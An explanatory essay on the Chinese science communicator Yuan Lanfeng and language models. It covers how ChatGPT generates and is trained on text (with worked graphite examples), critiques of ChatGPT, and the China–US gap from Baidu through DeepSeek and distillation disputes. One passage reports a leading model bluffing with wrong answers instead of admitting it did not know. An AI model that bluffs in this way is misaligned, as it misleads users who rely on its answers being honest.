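# Yuan Lanfeng on ChatGPT and Large Language Models

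## Who Yuan Lanfeng is and what ChatGPT changed

Yuan Lanfeng (袁岚峰) is a chemist at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) who is well known on the Chinese internet for explaining new science to the public. This work makes it likely that Yuan has commented on ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. The model can answer questions, write and program.

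Ten web searches found no dated essay, video or interview in which Yuan discusses ChatGPT or any later language model. The searches did not reach Yuan's own pages on the video site Bilibili, the messaging app WeChat or the news site Guancha, where such a piece is most likely to appear, so they may well have missed one.

### A chemist with a large audience

Yuan entered USTC's department of chemical physics in 1992, at 14, and received a doctorate in chemistry there in 2001. According to USTC's *YUAN Lanfeng Wins the Award of Popular Science Communicator* (2019), Yuan did postdoctoral research at Cornell from 2001 and at Princeton from 2004, then returned to USTC in 2006 as an associate researcher. The post is at the university's national research centre for microscale materials science. Yuan's supervisor at Cornell was Roald Hoffmann, a winner of the 1981 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

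Yuan's field is theoretical chemistry, and neither the degrees nor the posts involve machine learning. Yuan was, for example, the corresponding author of *Theoretical Investigations on Graphite Oxide Immersed in Water or Methanol* (2014). A theoretical chemist has the mathematics to follow how a model works (one of the central formulas is familiar in physical chemistry, as the worked example below shows). But Yuan would be an informed outsider on questions that require experience of building models, such as how far one laboratory trails another or which training method will keep producing improvements. The value of the commentary on those questions would depend on its evidence.

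Yuan's popular science work began in March 2015, when Chinese news reports illustrated a breakthrough in quantum teleportation with the transporter from *Star Trek*. Yuan thought the reporters had missed the physics, so he contacted colleagues in USTC's quantum information group and posted an explanation on the microblogging site Weibo. He later wrote an article to recruit Chinese volunteers for the 2016 Big Bell Test, a quantum physics experiment in which members of the public supplied random numbers by playing an online game, and he hosted the Chinese part of its video broadcast. His Weibo account grew from fewer than 8,000 followers at the time of the teleportation post to close to two million by January 2019.

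Yuan's video programme, *Keji Yuanren* (科技袁人), started on 1 January 2018. In a June 2019 profile for the Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *当科学家“走红” “科普网红”是如何炼成的?*, the reporters Yang (杨) and Liu (刘) counted more than 100 episodes and over 150 million plays. *Talk show makes science simple*, an English-language article from SHINE in Shanghai, also gives 150 million. In January 2019, the China Association for Science and Technology and the People's Daily Press honoured Yuan as one of China's popular science communicators of 2018. USTC's announcement of the honour that month put the number of plays at more than 10 billion, which cannot be right and looks like a mistake in converting *yi*, the Chinese unit of a hundred million.

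The best available guide to how Yuan might approach AI is how the programme handled subjects outside chemistry. He could present some topics straight away and needed a little catching up on others, but some he had to learn from nothing. One of these was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then still unproved. Yuan read about it for months and then gave it six episodes. He had a team of six people, two of them part-time students, but wrote every script himself. He told 杨 and 刘 that accuracy should take priority over liveliness when the two conflicted. He regularly complained about articles that turn settled physics, such as quantum entanglement, into mysticism about conscious particles and "quantum" meditation.

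Opinions that appear in these outlets may not be Yuan's. In 2019 the team planned a second format in which Yuan talks with specialists, so an opinion in one of those episodes may be the guest's. Fengyun zhi Sheng (风云之声), a WeChat account on science and technology linked with Yuan, also carries other people's articles. For example, 张 (2020), *袁岚峰呼吁加强中小学科学教育*, is a China Daily report by Zhang Zhihao that includes Yuan's call for more science teaching in schools, and USTC's science site reposted it under the account's name. An article on ChatGPT under the account's name is evidence of Yuan's opinion only if the byline is Yuan's. The latest dated statement by Yuan that the searches found is in Zhang's report of 14 September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

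### ChatGPT's release

Language models had existed for years before November 2022, when ChatGPT put one behind a plain chat window that anyone could type into. It gained a million users within five days and more than a hundred million in under two months, according to *超越 ChatGPT* ("Beyond ChatGPT") by 陈 (2023), published in a Shandong University journal. The program could hold a conversation, draft a document, make a plan and write computer code.

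In 1950 the computing pioneer Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if it could converse with people and convince them that it was human. Mackenzie (2023), in *生成式人工智能的惊人进展引发惊讶和担忧*, an article in the journal *Engineering*, reports that many users thought ChatGPT had passed this test and made it obsolete, but adds that the test was already losing credit as a definition of intelligence. ChatGPT also impressed specialists. Zhang Xiangyu, who led basic research at the Chinese AI company Megvii, used it every day after its release and paid more attention to its logic than to its store of facts. Zhang found that it tracked meaning over many turns of a conversation and worked out indirect references, both far better than expected.

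OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and registration required a phone number from a country where the service was available. In *chatgpt 会改变世界吗?*, a blog post from March, the programmer Fan (2023) describes getting around this by renting a virtual British number to receive the confirmation message, for about a dollar paid through Alipay, a Chinese payment app. This was cheap and easy for a programmer but still an obstacle for a casual user, and many Chinese readers presumably encountered ChatGPT through screenshots and other people's accounts.

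There was no Chinese equivalent to try instead. At the end of February 2023, *国内版ChatGPT“在路上”*, an article in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (文汇报), described the country's technology companies as somewhat caught off guard. Several had confirmed that they were developing a rival. Baidu planned to open its chatbot, Wenxin Yiyan, to the public in March, and Alibaba was testing one internally. The speech technology company iFlytek had stepped up its work in December and promised a first product in May.

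### How a language model produces text

A language model repeats one operation. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. The pieces are tokens: short words, fragments of longer words, Chinese characters, punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed list of them, usually tens of thousands or more. Software cuts the user's text into tokens and passes them to the network, which computes a score for every token on the list. A score can be any number, positive or negative. To turn the scores into probabilities, the program raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

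probability of token *i* = e^(score of *i*) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

Suppose the text so far is "Graphite is a form of" and, to keep the arithmetic short, only three tokens could come next. The scores here are invented.

| Next token | Score | e^score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| carbon | 4.0 | 54.60 | 84.4% |
| matter | 2.0 | 7.39 | 11.4% |
| lead | 1.0 | 2.72 | 4.2% |

The program now chooses one token. It can always take the most probable, but chatbots usually draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. With a random number between 0 and 1, anything below 0.844 gives "carbon", anything from there to 0.958 gives "matter", and the rest gives "lead". If the draw is 0.61, the program adds "carbon" to the text. The whole text, now one token longer, goes back into the network, which computes new scores, and the program chooses again. This continues until it draws a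 special token that marks the end of the answer.

The example also shows where some false statements come from. "Graphite is a form of matter" is true but useless. People often call the graphite in pencils "lead", so a model trained on what people write may give some probability to the false sentence "Graphite is a form of lead". At 4.2%, "lead" would come up about once in 24 draws, and the sentence would be as fluent as the true one. No step in the procedure above checks the sentence against a reference book. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination.

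Most systems also have a temperature setting. The program divides every score by the temperature before computing the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores in the example double, "carbon" rises to 98.0% and "lead" drops to 0.2%. At a temperature of 2, the scores halve and "lead" rises to 14.0%. Raising the temperature therefore makes the output more varied and less predictable. The name comes from physics. The same formula, with negative energies in place of the scores, is the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the share of molecules in each energy state at a given temperature.

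Since the steps repeat, the probabilities multiply. If a full stop has a 60% chance of following "carbon", the chance of getting "carbon" and then a full stop is 0.844 × 0.60, or about 51%. Multiplying through to the end gives the probability of an entire text. This makes the model generative in the technical sense set out in *ChatGPT及生成式人工智能现状及未来发展方向* by 张, 杨 and 徐 (2023) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The paper distinguishes discriminative models, which estimate the probability of a label given some data (whether an email is spam, say), from generative models, which estimate a joint probability distribution. A program can draw new examples from such a distribution, and for a language model each example is a piece of writing.

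### How training sets the scores

The scores depend on the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A large model has billions of them. OpenAI has not disclosed many details of ChatGPT's training, as the Fudan University philosopher Xu Yingjin points out, but the main stages are public: pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, then a stage of rewards and penalties.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are random too. The training program takes a passage and has the network predict each token from the ones before it. It then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If the passage reads "Graphite is a form of carbon", the network in the example gave "carbon" a probability of 84.4%,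 so the penalty is −ln 0.844, or 0.17. If the passage had said "lead" instead, the penalty would have been 3.17. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. If it could move the three scores directly, one step of standard size would raise "carbon" from 4.00 to 4.16 and lower the other two to 1.89 and 0.96, and the probability of "carbon" would rise to 87.4%. The program repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens or more. The method can use so much text because nobody has to label it; the next word is the right answer. To predict that text well, the network has to learn grammar and many facts, along with common errors.

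A useful by-product of pretraining on this scale is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the user's message without any change to its parameters. 张 and colleagues list it among ChatGPT's three key techniques, along with pretraining and human feedback. A model given the lines "ice: water" and "diamond: carbon", followed by "graphite:", will probably continue with "carbon", since the earlier lines make that continuation likely. A user can set a new task this way in a few seconds.

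A model fresh from pretraining is still a poor chatbot. Given a question, it may continue with five more, because lists of questions are common in its training text. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample requests and the model trains on those. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards the model for the kinds of answers people prefer. Usually, people pick the better of two answers, and a second network learns from their choices to assign a reward to any answer. The training program then adjusts the language model to make answers with high rewards more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the graphite example, let the reward be 1 for "carbon", 0 for "matter" and −1 for "lead". If the penalty has a weight of 1, the best result comes from adding each reward to the old score. The scores become 5, 2 and 0, and the probabilities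 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. The false answer now appears about once in 157 draws instead of once in 24. But if most of the people comparing answers had believed that pencils contain lead, the same arithmetic would have made the false answer more common.

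## How Yuan explained the models and judged their abilities

Without a dated piece by Yuan, it is unknown how he explained language models, whether he tested one, or what he thought about AI's dangers, human control of AI, and job losses.

Judging these models requires distinguishing fluency, understanding, reasoning and general intelligence. A model is fluent if its sentences read as though a competent person wrote them, as ChatGPT's did from its first day. Understanding is harder to define. By a modest definition, a model understands an idea if it can use the idea correctly in cases unlike those in its training text. A stronger definition also requires inner experience, and no exchange of text can show whether a model has that. Reasoning means getting from premises to a conclusion by valid steps. General intelligence means doing well at most tasks people can do, including unfamiliar ones.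 A system can have one of these abilities without the others. It can write a fluent but false sentence such as "Graphite is a form of lead", and a chess program can work through a position correctly but do nothing else.

### Xu Yingjin's objection

*"常人""自欺"与聊天软件* (2023), a paper by the philosopher Xu Yingjin, applies ideas from Martin Heidegger and Jean-Paul Sartre to chat software. Xu argued that ChatGPT was no real scientific innovation because it combined chatbots with deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), both of which had existed for a long time. Xu attributed its partial success to brute investment in training on enormous amounts of human text.

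Even if Xu is right about the ingredients, that doesn't show what the models can or can't do, because old techniques can do things in combination that neither could do alone. Early chatbots matched the user's words against rules that a programmer had written. Unlike ChatGPT, they could not pick up a new task from two or three examples in a message. Networks gain this ability when they train on enough text, which is arguably a scientific finding in its own right.

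Xu's use of Heidegger is closer to how the models work. Heidegger's *das Man*, often translated as "the They", is the anonymous public whose opinions people adopt without thinking them through. Xu expected ChatGPT to reproduce those opinions mechanically and wholesale. The training method partly supports this worry, as the mistake about pencils and lead showed. But the training text also includes experts correcting common opinion, and a user can ask for the correction.

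Xu also thought the software would worsen what Sartre called bad faith, self-deception about one's freedom. An example would be someone who follows a chatbot's advice on a hard decision and then feels the choice was never theirs. This claim is about users and could be true however capable the model was.

The paper's evidence on understanding comes from a test of how well ChatGPT could simulate dialogue. Xu found that it could not truthfully portray the inner conflicts of literary characters, and concluded that it could only imitate familiar patterns of dialogue and had no real insight into human psychology. This conclusion follows only if a program with such insight could write convincing scenes. That is doubtful, because plenty of people understand a friend's divided loyalties but could not put them into dialogue. Training may also have taught the model to tidy up conflicts that a novelist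 would leave unresolved, if the people comparing answers preferred clear and agreeable ones. One early model's failure is also weak evidence about what later models can do.

Xu was more positive about the practical value of the models. In an article written after the release of GPT-4, the successor to ChatGPT's original model, Xu warned that news stories about students cheating could mislead the public into thinking ChatGPT was useless for serious research. Chinese scientists were already using it and had learned a lot about how to use it. Xu advised people to get better at organising a broad map of the knowledge in their field, so that they could use the program's strengths and avoid its flaws. This is consistent with the earlier paper, since a tool can be useful without having any insight.

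### What models could do by late 2026

It is much harder in late 2026 to maintain that language models only recycle existing patterns. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the American AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture to which Yuan had given six episodes. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that Alpöge found the proof with the company's model, Claude. Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct on 21 November in *Lean verification of the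 Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Claude could not have copied this proof from its training text, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before. The result shows that a model can reason to a new conclusion through a very long series of valid steps, and it is strong evidence of understanding in the modest sense, at least in mathematics. It does not show whether the model has any inner experience, and it does not test insight into human psychology, which Xu denied that models have.

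Leading models still make things up. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) on how OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did in a test of factual knowledge. At its maximum effort setting, the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know on 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The rate excludes questions answered correctly, so a model that got 70 out of 100 right would, at 59%, have given about 18 wrong answers and admitted 12 times that it did not know. The figure bears more on whether to trust a model than on how intelligent it is, since intelligent people also bluff.

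Checking explains part of the contrast with the Riemann proof. Lean rejects a proof with a faulty step, so a model can keep trying until every step holds. Questions about names or dates usually have no such checker, so a confidently stated mistake can go unnoticed unless the model or its user looks the answer up.

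## Whether China was behind, and what research, industry and schools should do

A country can be behind in language models because a comparable product came out there later, because its models score lower on the same tests, or because it has less of what goes into a model: chips, data, skilled people and basic research. A country that is behind in one of these ways may not be behind in the others. For example, a company short of chips may still build a model that scores well, and a chatbot released late may still be good.

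Yuan's opinion of the gap is unknown, both before and after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and many people revised theirs. He did compare the two countries in another field, arguing in *评论:美国宣布量子互联网国家战略蓝图*, a July 2020 commentary, that an American plan for a quantum internet was an attempt to catch up with China. Such a network would distribute encryption keys in a way that no mathematical method could break. His evidence was that China had launched the world's first quantum science satellite, Micius, and built the first long-distance quantum communication line, from Beijing to Shanghai. He called this field one of the few sciences in which China was leading and not just keeping pace.

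The comparison rests on who built something first, which is easy to check, though scientists at Yuan's own university led both projects. By the same standard, China was behind in chatbots in November 2022, but Yuan may not have applied that standard to chatbots. In the commentary, he also mocked people who had dismissed quantum communication as useless because the Americans weren't pursuing it. He evidently did not judge what was worth doing by American priorities.

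### The gap in 2023

The gap in release dates was short. *Why China has yet to release a rival to ChatGPT* (Matsakis, 2023) reported in February that Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba had announced alternatives and that the share prices of Chinese AI companies were soaring. Baidu released its chatbot in March, less than four months after ChatGPT came out.

People in the industry, however, considered the products weaker than ChatGPT. Liu Xiaojie (2023) collected their opinions in May for the business news service Yicai, in *China-Made LLMs Lag Far Behind ChatGPT, Industry Sources Say*. Qiu Xipeng, who led the development of Fudan University's model Moss, said Chinese models were similar to ChatGPT at conversation but fell short as tools for work, and would need months to reach the same level. Yang Zhiming, founder of the AI company iDeepWise, put Chinese models one to two generations behind OpenAI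 in knowledge and learning ability.

Neither of them gave test scores, and a generation has no fixed length. OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so the first step took more than two years and the second less than four months. Yang said it was hard to say how long the gap was, because he expected OpenAI to keep speeding up.

Liu's sources disagreed more sharply about the cause. Zhang Zhen, founder of the technology company Whaty, thought computing power was no obstacle, since a Chinese developer could rent servers that cloud companies around the world leave idle at night. This would work for small jobs, but pretraining a large model is harder to fit into spare hours because thousands of chips have to run together for weeks and exchange results at every step. The United States had also restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in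 October 2022.

Huang Yan, a partner at an investment firm, attributed China's lag to a lack of money, saying that no Chinese developer had invested as much as OpenAI and that investors were waiting to see what happened. Tian Feng of the AI company SenseTime pointed to the cost of data as well as computing. Each of them may be right about the part of the business they know best, but none offered a way to tell which shortage mattered most.

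*关于我国人工智能发展现状的分析和建议*, an undated analysis on the website of Peking University's mathematics school, argues that China's main problem in AI was a shortage of top people who had mastered both algorithms and engineering. The analysis, written after ChatGPT's release, also describes chips as a weakness that China could not fix quickly. It treats data as a solvable problem because China had a huge market and enough people to clean and label data.

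The same analysis describes Chinese AI as strong in computer vision but relatively weak in natural language processing and reinforcement learning, both of which ChatGPT depends on. This imbalance explains how China could do well in image recognition and still be unprepared for a chatbot, and it fits the timing better than a general shortage of money or talent would.

In April 2023, Jiang reported in *China's ChatGPT quandary the result of a lack of vision* that Bao Yungang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had listed visionary leaders, first-rate teams and large funding as requirements for success like ChatGPT's. Bao also thought it mattered that OpenAI had changed in 2019 from a non-profit to a company that capped investors' profits at 100 times their investment. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University blamed China's lag on weak basic research, saying that no Chinese company was investing heavily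 in it or taking "the step from 0 to 1".

Bao wrote that one could equally ask why Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had not produced ChatGPT. Both are very strong in basic research, so his point counts against Liang's explanation. Much of the necessary research was also public. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. Unlike these universities and the Chinese companies, OpenAI had a team willing to spend a great deal of money on making one approach work at scale. That favours Bao's account, at least for the delay in releasing a first product.

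### DeepSeek

In May 2024, eight months before DeepSeek released R1, Zhao Hejuan (2024) said in *TMTPost CEO* that China was ten years behind the United States in AI. Zhao, who founded the Chinese media company TMTPost, noted that in 2022 China had about one-fifth as many top AI researchers as the United States, and thought the gap might have widened since.

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek trained this ability largely with a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't need people to compare answers. The model attempts the same problem several times, and a program checks each final answer. Suppose it tries a problem four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The training program subtracts the average from each reward and divides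 by the standard deviation:

- correct answer: (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 = about 1.7
- each wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 = about −0.6

It then makes the steps that led to the correct answer more probable and the others less so. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model therefore needs problems that it solves sometimes but not always.

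By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 averaged 79.8% on a 2024 American mathematics competition, and OpenAI's o1 averaged 79.2%. The difference is less than one problem out of 30, so the models were level on this test. Wu (2025), in *DeepSeek引发的AI创新和开源生态发展的思考*, likewise judged DeepSeek's models to be on a par with OpenAI's. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, about four months before R1.

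This is hard to reconcile with a ten-year lag. A count of researchers is a poor guide to what the best single team can do, and reinforcement learning, the method that produced R1, was one of the fields in which China was weak, according to the Peking University analysis.

Wu, who works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software, concluded more broadly that cheap training and operation had broken the monopoly on high-end computing. He described part of DeepSeek's approach as using software to make up for hardware. For example, V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion (5.5%) for any one token, which saves most of the computation. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's training run at about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour. That figure excludes earlier research, failed experiments and the later training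 that turned V3 into R1.

Investors briefly drew the same conclusion as Wu. The technology writer Mitch Leslie describes how shares in Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the chips used for AI, fell 17% on 27 January 2025. The $589 billion drop in its market value was the largest any company had suffered in a day. But the drop reflected expectations about future chip sales and didn't measure R1's abilities or China's supply of chips. DeepSeek had closed most of the gap in performance, but not the gap in chips. It had trained V3 on Nvidia chips modified to comply with American export rules. It also published its methods, so a company with more chips could use the same efficiencies to train a larger model.

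### The gap in 2026

By late 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published for others to run and adapt, are Chinese. They are some months behind the strongest American models. The gap is hard to measure with school-style tests because the best systems now get perfect scores, which don't show how much harder a problem they could have solved. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026).

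Chinese developers don't generally expect to take the lead soon. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) reports that in a January discussion, leading figures from Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and Knowledge Atlas put the chance of China leading at 20% or less. Their estimate could be wrong, but their caution is more credible because they have a commercial reason to sound confident.

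The main dispute is now about how China caught up. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the graphite example, human feedback raised the model's probability of answering "carbon" to 94.7%. A developer who then asked that model the question 1,000 times would get "carbon" about 947 times, "matter" 47 times and "lead" 6 times. A new model trained to predict those answers would have roughly the same probabilities, without its developer ever paying anyone to compare answers. It would also sometimes answer "lead", unless the developer could find and remove the false answers before training.

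Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competitors. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of large-scale distillation. According to the *‘DeepSeek’ directory* on the writer Gwern's website, Anthropic's 2026 report described more than 16 million conversations through more than 24,000 fake accounts. In September three American security agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies.

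Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), found no agreement on how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An unnamed American official said Washington sees it as the main reason they have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique. All of these sources have an interest in the answer, because accepting the American explanation over the Chinese one strengthens the case for restrictions.

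If each of the 16 million conversations contained 1,000 tokens of answers, the total would be 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 900 times as many, so distillation on this scale can't replace pretraining. The later stages need far less text. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, and the 16 million conversations are 20 times as many. So distillation could have contributed a lot to how well Chinese models reason and follow instructions, but the companies still had to do the expensive pretraining themselves. This fits "one factor among several" a little better than the official's version, but it doesn't rule out that distillation was the largest factor.

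Distillation is also more useful for catching up than for leading. Someone else has to build the stronger model first, and a copy is unlikely to be much better than the original except on problems where a program can check the answers. If the American official is right, Chinese models should stay a few months behind and fall further back whenever American companies block the fake accounts.

### Proposals for research and industry

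Whether Yuan has given AI researchers and companies any advice is unknown, but the people who diagnosed the gap made proposals. Tian wanted companies and national laboratories to build the world's largest public Chinese dataset together, because good data covering many fields and languages is expensive for each of them to collect alone. But a company with good data has a reason to keep it private, and foreign competitors could also use a public dataset.

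Liang proposed that China take time to develop a market that rewards people who do long-term exploratory work. Even if basic research doesn't explain why China lacked a chatbot in 2022, it may determine who finds the next method, and a country that only follows published work will usually adopt new methods after others. But a company that pays for such work can't keep all the benefit, since its competitors can read the results. This is a good reason for governments and universities to pay for much of it.

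After R1 came out, Wu recommended learning from DeepSeek's openness. When a company publishes a model, hospitals and factories can run it on their own machines, and outside programmers can improve the software around it. DeepSeek gained users worldwide this way. But anyone else can also sell access to a published model, so openness suits a company with another source of income better than one that relies on its model for income.

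### Schools

Yuan's published advice on education dates from September 2020 and does not concern language models. It appeared in Zhang's China Daily report on scientists' reactions to a speech in which President Xi Jinping had asked for original breakthroughs in basic research and more inquisitive young scientists. Yuan said primary and middle schools should strengthen mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology so that children become curious about these subjects. He objected to reforms that cut the subjects because young students find them abstract and difficult, and argued that such cuts harm the long-term supply of good scientists. He also wanted a curriculum that develops the ability to innovate.

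The report also recommends new university courses in basic and interdisciplinary science, and new ways to attract talented students to basic research. These recommendations are unattributed, so they may be Yuan's or the reporter's.

A likely objection is that more teaching doesn't reliably make students more curious. A child who spends the extra hours drilling for examinations may come to dislike physics, and those hours have to come from other subjects or free time. The objection applies only partly to Yuan, who wanted a better curriculum as well as more teaching. But the two aims can conflict. A ministry can add hours more easily than it can train teachers to make an abstract subject interesting, and a reform that only added hours could increase students' workload without producing more scientists.

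His argument fits the later finding that China's main shortage in AI was top people. Understanding the algorithms requires mathematics, and students who drop it early seldom come back to it. But school reform would have been too slow to close the gap of 2023. A child who was 12 when Yuan spoke might finish a doctorate around 2035, and DeepSeek closed much of the gap with people who were already trained. Schools also cannot fix the engineering half of the shortage, because people learn to train large models mostly by training them, which takes chips.

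Language models have complicated the case since 2020. If they can do a growing share of mathematical research, a country may need fewer people to do it, and producing scientists becomes a weaker reason for teaching every child more mathematics. There is now a stronger reason to teach it, which is that people who rely on a model need to know enough to notice its hallucinations. It is unknown whether Yuan has kept, extended or dropped his 2020 view in response.
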